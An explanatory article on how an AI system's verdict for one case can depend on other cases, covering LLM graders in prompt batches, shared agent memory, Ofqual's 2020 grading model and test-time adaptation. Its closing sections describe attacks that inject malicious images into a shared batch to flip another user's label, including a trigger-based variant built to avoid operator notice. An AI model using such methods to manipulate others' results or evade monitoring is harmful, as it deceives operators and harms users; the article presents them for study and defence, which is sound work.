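# When an AI's answer for one case depends on the other cases it sees

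## What it means for one answer to depend on other cases

An AI system that judges many cases shows cross-case dependence if its answer for one case can change when only the other cases change. A case is anything that should receive its own answer, such as a pupil, an online comment, a job applicant, a user's request or a test question. People who rely on these systems usually assume that a pupil's grade depends only on the pupil's work, and that the decision to remove a comment depends only on what the comment says.

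The assumption fails for one short science answer. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-4B a question from SciEntsBank, a collection of student answers with human grades. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer places the optimum within the range. One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human grader accepted. When the prompt contained only this answer, the model also called it correct, with a probability of 0.97. Xie and Alanwar then placed the answer in three random groups of 25. The model called it partly correct in the first group (probability 1.00) and the second (0.85), but correct in the third (1.00). Each probability was high enough that anyone who saw only one of the four verdicts would take it as settled.

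This answer was chosen as an illustration because it changes, but others change too. On this task and on judging harmful comments, a new random grouping of the cases changed 11–22% of decisions in five models of similar size.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens as input and produces another sequence of tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and they average about 3.5 English characters in Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. The input, called the prompt, may hold instructions, documents, earlier messages or 25 student answers. Its maximum length is the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the context window of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as 1,000,000 tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters. Developers therefore usually have room for many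 short cases in one prompt.

The model writes its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one, and the selected token becomes part of the input for the next step. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperature zero the software always selects the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Xie and Alanwar used greedy decoding throughout, so random selection did not affect the grade of the student's answer.

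A model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the surrounding software supplies it again. An agent is software that does this. Tirmazi and colleagues define it as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and executes the actions the model requests. The agent adds a user's message to its stored state and sends that state to the model, which replies with text or with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or query a database. The agent runs the tool, adds the result to the state and calls the model again, until the model replies without requesting a tool. When the state outgrows the context window, the agent summarises it or keeps only a selection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that agents work "with little to no human oversight", so nobody may be watching what an agent carries over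 from one task to another.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. Cross-case dependence is a property of the system. The same model, Qwen3-4B, processes a student's answer alone if the developer sends one answer per prompt, and alongside 24 others if the developer sends 25.

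### Separability, defined

Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable when neither the company of a case nor its place in that company affects the verdict. They describe the surroundings of a case *i* by a context *c* with three parts:

- membership: which other cases share the batch;
- order: the sequence in which those other cases stand;
- slot: the position of case *i* itself.

(Engineers also use "context" for the whole input to a model. In this definition it has only the narrower sense.) Let Y_i(c) be the answer that the system gives to case *i* in context *c*. The system is separable if

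Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′) for every case *i* and all contexts *c* and *c′*.

The three random groups in the example differ in membership, order and slot at once, so the example shows that the grader is not separable but does not show which of these differences affected the grade. To find out, an experimenter has to vary them selectively, for example by shuffling the 24 neighbours while keeping the student's answer in its slot.

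Separability requires each case to get the same answer in all its contexts, so a single pair of contexts with different answers refutes it. No test can confirm it by checking every context, because with 2,000 cases and prompts of 25, each case has more than 10^80 possible contexts. Confidence that a system is separable has to come from how it was built or from a sample of contexts with a stated margin of error.

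Xie and Alanwar also define a weaker property for decisions. Suppose a website promotes every review that a model rates four stars or higher. A review that gets four stars in one batch and five in another violates separability of the rating, but the website promotes it both times. Whether the weaker property is enough depends on what people do with the output.

Their contexts all have the same number of cases. A grader could in principle give a case the same verdict in every batch of 25 and a different one when it sees the case alone. To rule that out, we have to count the case alone as another context, one with no other cases in it. The verdict on the case alone is a convenient reference point because no other cases could have influenced it, but a model can be wrong about a case alone as easily as in a batch.

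### Four routes

Other cases can get into an answer in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

The developer may fit or normalise the decision rule on the same cases it will decide. Normalising means expressing each score relative to the group's average and spread, so the same score can give a different result in a different group. For example, a mark of 60 is one standard deviation above the mean in a group with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but one standard deviation below it in a group with a mean of 70 and the same spread. The result depends on which cases are in the group but not on their order, because reordering the marks doesn't change their average or spread.

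A second way an answer can depend on other cases is through the hardware. Servers that run language models for many customers process several requests together in one pass, as a server batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about software for running such servers, explains that batch size affects how the processor splits up long sums. Because computers round as they add, a different split can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different word. The other requests can be unrelated to the affected one. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that batch size varies with the load on the server, so a user's answer may depend on how many other people send requests at the same time.

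Developers can also put several cases in one prompt, called a prompt batch, and ask for an answer to each, usually to avoid paying for the same instructions with every case. The model then computes each answer from everything in its input so far. When it writes the verdict on the twelfth student, its input includes the texts of the other 24 students and the eleven verdicts it has already written. Nothing in the usual design of a language model restricts the calculation to the twelfth student's text.

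The last route is shared state, meaning text, records or files that an agent stores while serving one user and retrieves while serving another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. User A asks for the number of patients "last year", and the agent correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, for which the correct answer is 2, and the agent stores this definition. User C then asks A's original question and gets 2, which is wrong. B did nothing improper, but the agent did not keep track of the fact that the definition was only B's. With shared state, only earlier users can affect later ones, whereas the requests in a server batch are processed together.

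### Four things that look similar

A model's dependence on its training data does not by itself count as cross-case dependence. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, using a large body of examples. Once they stop, the weights are the same for every case that arrives. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it describes the context window as a "working memory", separate from the corpus on which the model was trained. Fitting on the test cases comes closest to blurring this distinction, because it is also a form of learning from data. But unlike training examples, the cases in a normalised group are themselves awaiting a verdict, and each helps set the standard for the others.

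With the temperature above zero, random sampling can make a chatbot answer the same question differently twice in a row, without any other case being involved. The student's grade changed even under greedy decoding, which removes this randomness. Variation that remains at temperature zero may still come from the rounding differences of the server route rather than from the neighbours in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar therefore also ran the same prompts one at a time, to see how many decisions change from numerical noise alone.

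Regrouping the cases also changes the text of the prompt, and language models are sensitive to wording, so any change of text might have had the same effect. Xie and Alanwar tested this by renaming the labels that identify the items and, separately, by rewording the instruction. In the first random group, the science answer was still judged partly correct after either change. When judged alone, it was still judged correct under new labels. Other verdicts did change under these trivial edits, so a count of decisions changed by regrouping means little unless it is compared with the count changed by edits like these.

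An answer can also depend on the user's own history. Someone who told an assistant yesterday to use metric units will expect metric units today, and nobody else's request is involved. Yang and colleagues accordingly count only transfers between two different users. But one user can submit cases that belong to different people. If a teacher pastes thirty pupils' essays one after another into a single conversation, the teacher's own history includes, by the thirtieth essay, the work of 29 other pupils. Cases should therefore be distinguished by who should receive an answer of their own, even if one person types them all.

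### The assumption of no interference

Statisticians faced the same problem long before language models existed. In causal inference, the study of what a treatment does to those who receive it, each unit *i* has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1) if treated and Y_i(0) if not. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this notation assumes no interference, meaning that a unit's potential outcomes do not depend on other units' treatments. Infectious disease is a standard example of a violation. Whether an unvaccinated child catches measles depends on how many classmates are vaccinated, so the child has no single outcome "without vaccination". Without the assumption, each unit in a group of 25 could have 2^25 potential outcomes, or about 33.6 million, instead of two.

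Separability includes the no-interference assumption, applied to the cases in a batch, and also rules out any effect of the case's own slot. Donald Rubin中 named a similar combination the stable unit treatment value assumption. It consists of no interference and the condition that the treatment has no hidden versions, and one could regard grading in slot 1 and grading in slot 14 as two versions of the same treatment. *Regression and Causality* (2020) gives Rubin's 1986 wording, under which a unit's value stays the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive".

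If an AI grader is not separable, the grade it gives an answer has no definite value until someone specifies the other answers it sees, just as the child's risk of measles has no definite value until someone specifies the classmates. Anyone with access to the model can test for this dependence directly by submitting the same answer again alongside different ones and comparing the grades. An epidemiologist can't run the equivalent test, because the same child can't go through the same winter again with different classmates.

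### When dependence is the purpose

Some tasks require comparison. A search engine has to rank pages against each other, and a jury with a single prize has to compare the entries. Xie and Alanwar cite earlier work that puts items into one prompt so that the model can compare them. Shared state also has legitimate uses. A team may want an agent to remember what a colleague found out yesterday, and Yang and colleagues say they do not aim to eliminate all transfer between users.

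In a contest, the winner should depend on who else entered (membership) but not on the order in which the judge looks at the entries. An effect of order or slot is therefore a defect even in a system whose whole job is comparison.

We should therefore ask whether a system's operators intended the dependence and told the people concerned. For the science answer, the dependence was unintended, since the task supplied a reference answer as the standard and the other 24 students were included to save money. Disclosure matters even when the comparison is deliberate, because a pupil who believes that the grade reflects only the work on the page has no reason to ask about the group. Whether a relative grade is fair even with full disclosure is a separate question, which became a public dispute over England's 2020 exam grades.

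## England's 2020 exam grades: pupils graded by their school's distribution

In August 2020, exam boards in England issued A-level grades to about 275,000 students who had not sat exams. Pupils usually take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to choose among applicants. The government had cancelled the exams in March because of the coronavirus pandemic, and the boards calculated most of the grades with a statistical model. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, chose every step of the model rather than using machine learning, and it published the formulas. This makes the case an unusually well-documented public example of a system that uses data about a group to decide individual results.

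The exam boards lowered the grade proposed by a student's teachers in 39.1% of 718,276 entries, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2% (Ofqual, 2020, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*). An entry is one student in one subject. Most reductions were by a single grade, but most students take three subjects, so a student could lose several grades in total. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) reported in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that 68% of candidates had at least one calculated grade below their teachers' grade, and 10.3% lost three or more grades in total. Students received the calculated grades on 13 August, and Ofqual withdrew them on 17 August.

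### How the boards calculated a grade

For each subject, a school sent the exam boards the grade it thought each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils within each grade. Ofqual asked for the ranking because teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their exact grades. A teacher who overestimates every pupil by one grade can still rank them correctly.

The boards then followed these steps for each subject at each school. The figures are from Ofqual's worked example and show the share of pupils with a B or better.

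1. They looked up the school's results in the subject for 2017 to 2019. In the example, 38 of 89 pupils had a B or better, or 42.7%.
2. They compared this year's pupils with the earlier ones by their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. National data show how often pupils with given GCSE results go on to get a B or better. On that basis the boards would have expected 38.3% of the earlier pupils to do so and 43.7% of the 2020 pupils.
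3. They adjusted the school's past share by this difference. Some pupils have no GCSE record, so they scaled the adjustment by the proportion who do (in the past or the current group, whichever is lower), which was 0.89.
4. They assigned grades down the ranking until the shares matched the prediction as closely as possible.
5. They placed all pupils in the country on one scale of notional marks, according to their rank and their school's prediction, and set national grade boundaries on it.

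In symbols, the predicted share of pupils with grade *k* or better is

P_k = c_k + r(q_k − p_k),

where c_k is the school's past share, p_k and q_k are the shares expected from the GCSE results of the past and current pupils, and r is the proportion with GCSE records. For grade B this gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%. The school had 35 pupils in 2020, so the first 17 in the ranking got a B or better.

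The teachers' proposed grades do not appear in the formula. In a large class they affected only the order of the pupils, so a school that had proposed an A for everybody but ranked them in the same order would have received the same results. In the example, the boards left the 35th pupil ungraded because they predicted that only 96.9% of the class would reach an E, the lowest passing grade. Nationally, 28% of the roughly 20,000 entries for which teachers proposed an E came out ungraded, according to figures from Noden and colleagues.

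The last step made a pupil's grade depend on pupils at other schools too. Ordinary A-level grades also depend partly on other candidates, because exam boards use statistical predictions for the national cohort when they set grade boundaries. But one candidate among tens of thousands hardly changes a national boundary, and examiners also look at pupils' scripts before setting it. In 2020 there were no scripts, and the group with the most influence on a pupil's grade could be a class of 20.

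Statistical predictions are unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in those cases. It measured class size by H, the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data. If H was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If H was above 15, the prediction alone set the distribution. Between 5 and 15, the weight shifted linearly. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils had H = 1/(0.5/8 + 0.5/24) = 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12)/(15 − 5), or 30%.

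Teachers' grades were generous on the whole, so pupils with few classmates had an advantage. About 70% of the schools and colleges that offered German had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 8% for psychology. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. In evidence to Parliament, Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, acknowledged the advantage for small schools, and for private schools in particular (Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*). He said Ofqual had known about it but found no solution.

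### A stronger classmate joins

Suppose that a class has 20 pupils, and that 40% of the 60 pupils who took the subject at the school in the previous three years got a B or better. This year's pupils have equally good GCSE results, so the predicted share stays at 40%. Under Ofqual's formula, the pupil with rank ρ in a class of n gets at least grade *k* if

(ρ − 0.5)/n ≤ P_k,

provided that the national boundaries do not move in the last step. A pupil called Ruth is eighth. Her value is 7.5/20 = 37.5%, so she gets a B, which is also the grade that her teachers proposed.

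A new pupil joins, and the teachers rank him first. Ruth's work has not changed, but she is now ninth of 21, so her value is 8.5/21 = 40.5%. If the new pupil's GCSE results are average for the class, the predicted share is still 40% and Ruth gets a C. The same happens if he has moved from abroad and has no GCSE record.

If his GCSE results were excellent, however, Ruth keeps her B. In Ofqual's sample data, 94.5% of pupils in the top group by GCSE results got a B or better, so adding one of them raises the predicted share to (20 × 40% + 94.5%)/21 = 42.6%. The model could therefore allow for a strong newcomer, but only if he had already done well in exams two years earlier.

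The grader is not separable, because Ruth's grade depends on who else is in her class. The order in which a computer reads the names does not affect the grades, because each name comes with the rank the teachers gave that pupil.

Ofqual knew that pupils in a class were competing for grades. Some candidates study privately and have only a loose connection with the school that enters them for an exam, and people worried that schools would rank them low to protect their own pupils. Ofqual therefore told the exam boards to calculate the other pupils' grades without the private candidates, then fit each private candidate into the ranking. A private candidate ranked between two pupils with a C also got a C. This stopped private candidates from affecting the other pupils' grades, though their own grades still depended on those pupils. The boards could not have done this for every pupil, because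 the method needed a group of other pupils whose grades had already been calculated.

A school's record could also rule out a grade. The best pupil in a class of 20 had a value of 0.5/20, or 2.5%, so nobody in the class could get the top grade, A*, in the fourth step unless its predicted share was at least 2.5%. If nobody at the school had got an A* in three years and the 2020 pupils' GCSE results were no better, the predicted share was zero, however able the best pupil was. Taylor told Parliament that Ofqual had worried about bright students in historically low-attaining schools. Ofqual estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, but it could not tell in advance which grades to change and relied on appeals to correct them.

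### Why a group can improve an estimate

There is a sound statistical reason for using other people's results to estimate one person's. Suppose each pupil *i* has a true level θ_i, and x_i is a single noisy measurement of it, such as a mark on a short test. An unusually high mark is more likely than an average one to include some good luck. A statistician can allow for this by moving every mark part of the way towards the group's mean, which is called shrinkage:

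est_i = w x_i + (1 − w) mean.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The noisier the measurements are compared with the differences between pupils, the lower it should be.

In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved a surprising result about this. When someone estimates three or more quantities at once from measurements with independent, normally distributed errors, a suitable form of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than using each measurement by itself. This holds whatever the true values are, even if the quantities have nothing to do with one another. Willard James and Stein gave an explicit formula in 1961. In the version that shrinks towards the group's own mean, which needs at least four quantities, the weight for *m* quantities is

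w = 1 − (m − 3)σ² / Σ(x_i − mean)²,

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

Efron and Morris applied the idea to baseball in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975). They used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. According to an online explainer, *Stein's Paradox*, the total squared error was 0.077 when each player's early average served as the prediction and 0.022 after shrinkage.

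The theorem concerns the total, and some individuals can be worse off. If we treat the group mean as known, the expected squared error for one pupil is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²(θ_i − mean)².

The first term is the noise that remains after shrinkage. The second is the error from pulling this pupil towards the others, and it grows with the square of the pupil's distance from them. The table shows five pupils with a mean level of 58. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and w = 0.5.

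| Pupil | True level | Expected squared error, own mark only | Expected squared error, after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 41 |
| B | 52 | 100 | 34 |
| C | 54 | 100 | 29 |
| D | 56 | 100 | 26 |
| E | 78 | 100 | 125 |
| Total | | 500 | 255 |

The total expected error falls by almost half, but pupil E's rises by a quarter, and E's estimate averages 68, ten points too low. With these numbers, shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for any pupil more than about 17 points from the mean, though a pupil that far below the mean would get an error in their favour.

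Ofqual considered a rule much like this one, in which the teachers' grades would have had a weight of 6/(H + 6). For Ruth's original class of 20, where H is 30, that weight is one sixth. Ofqual rejected the rule because generous teachers would have kept some influence even in large classes. The model it adopted went further than shrinkage usually does. For classes above the threshold, the school's record and the GCSE results determined how many pupils got each grade, and the teachers' judgement of individual pupils determined only which pupils got which grade.

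### Two kinds of justice

A pupil in E's position can accept that the method reduces the total error and still object to the grade. A distinction the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974) helps explain why. Noncomparative justice covers cases where we can work out what a person is due without looking at anyone else. For example, an innocent defendant should be acquitted however the court treats other defendants. Comparative justice covers cases such as awarding a prize or dividing a cake, where what one person is due depends on the others.

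A-level grades raise both kinds of claim. A chemistry grade records what a pupil can do in chemistry, so it should depend on the pupil's own work. If Ruth's work was worth a B, giving her a C was a noncomparative injustice, even if the boards applied the same formula to every pupil in the country. Universities also use grades to choose between applicants, so a pupil with strict teachers has a comparative complaint if an equally good pupil elsewhere gets a higher grade from generous ones. Ofqual's main argument for the model was comparative. In a normal year, an exam largely meets both claims, because pupils at different schools answer the same questions and examiners mark what each of them wrote. Without exams, the boards had to meet one claim less fully in order to better meet the other.

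Computer scientists have a formal notion that is close to Feinberg's noncomparative one. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed that a decision rule is individually fair if it treats similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and let D measure how different their outcome probabilities are. The rule is fair if

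D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y.

In the notation M(x), the rule takes one person at a time. The 2020 model doesn't fit this notation, because Ruth's grade depended on her class and school as well as on her. If d measures only the quality of pupils' work, two equally good pupils are at distance zero and should get the same grade, but the model could give them different grades if their schools had different records. Ofqual could reply that a school's record is evidence of how good its pupils' work would have been, and so belongs in d. This disagreement can't be settled using the definition, because whoever applies it chooses d.

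Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that a rule that is fair for each person separately can become unfair when people compete for limited places. Suppose two equally qualified candidates apply for one place, and a fair rule accepts each with probability 0.5. If the selector considers them in turn and stops once the place is filled, the first has a 0.5 chance and the second only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Considering them in random order gives each a 0.375 chance, which is fair between them. But either would have had a 0.5 chance as the only applicant, so each candidate's chance still depends on who else applies.

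This is unavoidable for a university course, because places are limited. But any number of pupils in a class can earn a B. Ruth's class had a limit only because the model fixed the number of Bs.

### The regulator's defence and the withdrawal

Ofqual had good evidence that using the teachers' grades unadjusted would cause a large rise in results. Teachers' grades would have increased the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Students from the years before and after would have had to compete with applicants whose grades were inflated. Schools also differed in how optimistic their grades were, which would have affected pupils' chances. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of standardisation.

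Ofqual also tested the model by using earlier data to predict the 2019 results. Among schools with at least ten entries in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. An error of one grade can still lose a pupil a university place. The test also used rankings based on the marks pupils actually got in 2019. Teachers in 2020 had to rank their pupils without those marks, so the test did not measure how much error their ranking mistakes would add.

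Using past results was also a problem for pupils at schools that had improved. Ofqual decided against projecting such trends because few schools follow one. In its analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason to expect little gain in overall accuracy from projecting trends, but the grades of pupils at schools that had improved still depended on the results of weaker predecessors.

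Later evidence mostly does not support many critics' belief that the model systematically disadvantaged poorer pupils. After accounting for schools and subjects, Noden and colleagues found no evidence that socio-economic background affected the chance of losing three or more grades. The chance was slightly higher for girls and for Asian students, with a predicted 15.7% for a white girl at a typical school and 14.5% for a white boy. Taylor told Parliament that A and A* students in disadvantaged areas had done relatively better with the model than without it. But a method that treats groups about equally can still give many individuals the wrong grade. Noden and colleagues point out that nobody can know which grade was right for a particular candidate, because the exam never took place.

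The Office for Statistics Regulation, the statistics watchdog, reviewed the grading at the request of the Royal Statistical Society, which was concerned about "significant inconsistencies" in the grades (Royal Statistical Society, *RSS welcomes publication of OSR review*). *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) concluded that the exam regulators of all four UK nations had placed great confidence in models' ability to predict a single grade for each pupil and had not fully explained the uncertainty. Most checks were on aggregate results, and staff reviewed few individual results before results day. The reviewers thought that the regulators could have predicted the concern over pupils whose grades differed greatly from their teachers' predictions.

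Taylor doubted that a better algorithm would have made much difference. He concluded that people will not trust a grading process that denies them "the ability to affect their fate" in a fair test. Ruth could do nothing about her new classmate, and by the time the boards calculated her grade, the only exams left to sit were those Ofqual planned for the autumn. For many students, these would have come too late for that year's university places.

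Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, announced that students would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. Ruth would have got her B back, and no newcomer could have pushed her below it. The model still set the result only for the roughly 2% of entries whose calculated grade was above the teachers' grade.

The result was the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. Cambridge Assessment's *An analysis of grade boundary marks in A levels and GCSEs* estimates how far the 2019 grade boundaries would have had to fall to match the 2020 standard. The average fall would have been 0.45 of a grade for one maths specification and 1.05 grades for computer science, the largest in any subject with more than 1,000 students.

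## Classifiers that adjust themselves to the batch they are tested on

Ofqual's model used data about the pupils of 2020 to grade those same pupils, without producing a general rule for recognising B-grade chemistry. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, defended this approach in general, arguing that someone who needs answers to particular questions should not solve a broader problem on the way to them. Labelling 200 photographs that have just arrived is easier than finding a rule that classifies every photograph anyone might take. Transductive inference means answering directly for a given set of test cases, with the help of that set. The more common approach, inductive inference, first fixes a rule from training examples and then applies it to each case separately.

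Suppose we measure one number for each case and have two labelled examples, an A at 0 and a B at 10. An inductive rule might put the boundary halfway, at 5, so a new case at 6 would be a B. A transductive method could instead put the boundary in the widest gap between all known points, including the test cases, on the assumption that the two categories form separate clusters. If the test cases are at 2, 4, 6 and 9, the widest gap is between 6 and 9, and the case at 6 is an A. If they are at 1, 6, 7 and 9, the widest gap is between 1 and 6, and the same case is a B. The method is therefore not separable, though the unlabelled cases may well make its answers more accurate.

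### Normalising with the test batch

Image classifiers often do worse when fog, a new camera or some other change in conditions alters the pictures. Test-time adaptation is meant to correct this during use. The classifier adjusts itself to a batch of unlabelled images before labelling them. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, count test-time adaptation as transductive inference in Vapnik's sense. Researchers have since extended the idea to language models that learn from the test questions.

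The adjustment usually takes place in the network's batch normalisation layers. An image classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which roughly measure how strongly an image shows some pattern. A batch normalisation layer puts each kind of activation on a common scale. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, give the formula as

z′ = γ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where z is the activation, μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which stretch and shift the result, during training.

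A conventional network also takes μ and σ² from its training images and keeps them fixed, so an image gets the same answer whatever else is in the batch. Test-time normalisation replaces them with the mean and variance of the current test batch. For example, an image might produce an activation of 3, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε negligible. In the batch {3, 1, 1, 3} the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the activation becomes (3 − 2)/1 = +1. In the batch {3, 5, 5, 3} the mean is 4 and the variance is again 1, so the same image's activation becomes (3 − 4)/1 = −1. In many networks the next operation turns negative numbers into zero, so the pattern would register in the first batch but not in the second.

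(Real networks compute each activation at many positions in an image, and the mean runs over all positions in all images of the batch. A single image therefore still has some influence on its own mean, but in a batch of 200 it is small.)

The benefit comes from the same subtraction. Suppose fog raises every activation by 2, so that {3, 1, 1, 3} becomes {5, 3, 3, 5}. A network that uses the old mean of 2 and variance of 1 would pass on {3, 1, 1, 3}, which is far from the values it was trained on. If it uses the foggy batch's mean of 4 instead, it passes on {1, −1, −1, 1}, the same values as on a clear day.

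### Learning from its own confidence

Many methods add a second step. Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the network so that it becomes more confident about the batch. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to label *k*. With two labels, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. No correct labels are needed to compute it. The whole procedure for one batch is as follows:

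1. The network computes the batch's mean and variance in each normalisation layer and uses them in place of the stored ones.
2. It computes label probabilities for every image and their entropy.
3. It changes γ and β by one small step in the direction that reduces the entropy, and leaves its other weights alone.
4. It labels the images with the updated values, which it also keeps for the next batch.

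With normalisation alone, the order of the images makes no difference. With the entropy step, an image's label can depend on batches that the network processed earlier, because γ and β carry over from one batch to the next.

Researchers usually measure the gains on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C, versions of standard photo collections with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on them, and all six significantly raised accuracy. Most of the gain can come from normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten kinds of object, the error rate was 10.7% with normalisation alone and 10.5% with Tent. Tent's extra step helped more on ImageNet-C, where it cut the error rate from 47.8% to 45.5%.

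### When the batch is unusual

Test-time normalisation works if the batch's mean differs from the training mean because conditions have changed. If it differs because the batch contains a different mix of classes, normalisation removes information that the classifier needs. For example, an activation might be about 3 for dogs and about 1 for cats. A mixed batch {3, 1, 1, 3} becomes {1, −1, −1, 1}, which separates the dogs from the cats. A camera outside a kennel might produce a batch of four dogs, {3.2, 2.8, 2.8, 3.2}. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so it also becomes {1, −1, −1, 1}, and two of the dogs now have the value that normally indicates a cat.

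The same thing happens when a stream is correlated, meaning that neighbouring images resemble each other, as successive video frames do. The whole stream may contain as many cats as dogs even though very few batches do. Small batches also cause problems because their means vary a lot by chance. Minimising entropy does not prevent these problems, because a network that labels every image "cat" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero.

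Park and colleagues describe several methods for such streams. One is to keep a running average of the statistics instead of starting afresh with every batch:

μ̂_t = α μ̂_{t−1} + (1 − α) μ_t.

Here μ_t is the mean of the current batch, and the average starts from the training mean. With α = 0.8, the value they used, a batch of dogs moves the average only a fifth of the way towards that batch's mean. However, the network also adapts more slowly to a real change, such as fog.

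### Changing the answer for somebody else's image

If a batch holds images from several users, one user can deliberately influence another's result, as Wu and colleagues showed in 2023. Earlier attacks on classifiers in use had altered the image that the attacker wanted the classifier to misread. Wu and colleagues left that image unchanged and added others to its batch. The added images shifted the mean and variance in successive layers, which changed the normalised activations of every other image, including the target.

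Each attempt used one image from a batch of 200 and a wrong label, both picked at random, and succeeded if the classifier gave the image that label. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the six adaptation methods.

| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | not reported | not reported | 58–81% |
| 10 (5%) | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
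| 20 (10%) | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 83–93% | almost 100% | not reported |

On ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in at least 92.8% of 375 attempts when malicious images made up 5% of the batch. It succeeded much less often on the CIFAR collections with the same share. An attacker could also aim to cause errors across the rest of the batch. With 10% malicious images, the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% under normalisation alone, and from 45.5% to 75.0% under Tent.

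These figures are for an attacker who knew the network's weights and could read all the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this information might be hard to get in practice, but suggest that a malicious insider might have it.

Wu and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by mixing the batch's statistics with the fixed ones from training, which no test image can influence. On ImageNet-C, they could give the training statistics a weight of 0.6 before accuracy began to fall. Combining this with a network trained to resist manipulated images reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% when 10% of the batch was malicious. Methods that adapt to one image at a time would avoid the problem altogether, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

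### The median as a defence

Park and colleagues traced the weakness to the mean. If *m* of the *n* values in a batch are malicious and each lies a distance L above the mean of the others, the overall mean moves by mL/n. An attacker can make L as large as they like, so a single malicious value can move the mean any distance. Park and colleagues proved that the median, the middle value, can move only a limited distance as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. In the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, for example, replacing 5 with 1,000 raises the mean from 3 to 202 but leaves the median at 3.

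Their method, MedBN, therefore subtracts the batch's median instead of its mean. It still measures spread by the average squared distance from the median, so the proof does not cover that part of the formula. They also tried a median there, which defended well but made the classifier substantially less accurate.

When normalisation was the only adaptation method, MedBN reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet-C from 97.8% to 0.4%, with 10% malicious images. On CIFAR-10-C, with 20% malicious images, it reduced the rate from 83.9% to 19.2%. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error on ImageNet-C from 66.6% to 69.6%. MedBN makes it harder for a few images to dominate the others, but it does not make the classifier separable, because every image can still affect the median.

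*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) addresses another weakness of earlier attacks, that an operator might notice them. The operator of an adapting classifier doesn't know the correct labels and so can't track its accuracy, but can count how often it gives each label. Attacks that push the classifier towards labelling one image "cat" tend to affect similar images in the same way, and a sudden rise in "cat" labels would look suspicious.

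This attack aims to make the classifier misread only images that carry a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corners or a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. The attacker prepares the malicious images by simulating many mixed batches on a copy of the original network. Images with the trigger should get the chosen label, and other predictions should change little. These two aims conflicted at almost every step, and the method gives priority to the first. Unlike the 2023 attacker, this one cannot see other users' images.

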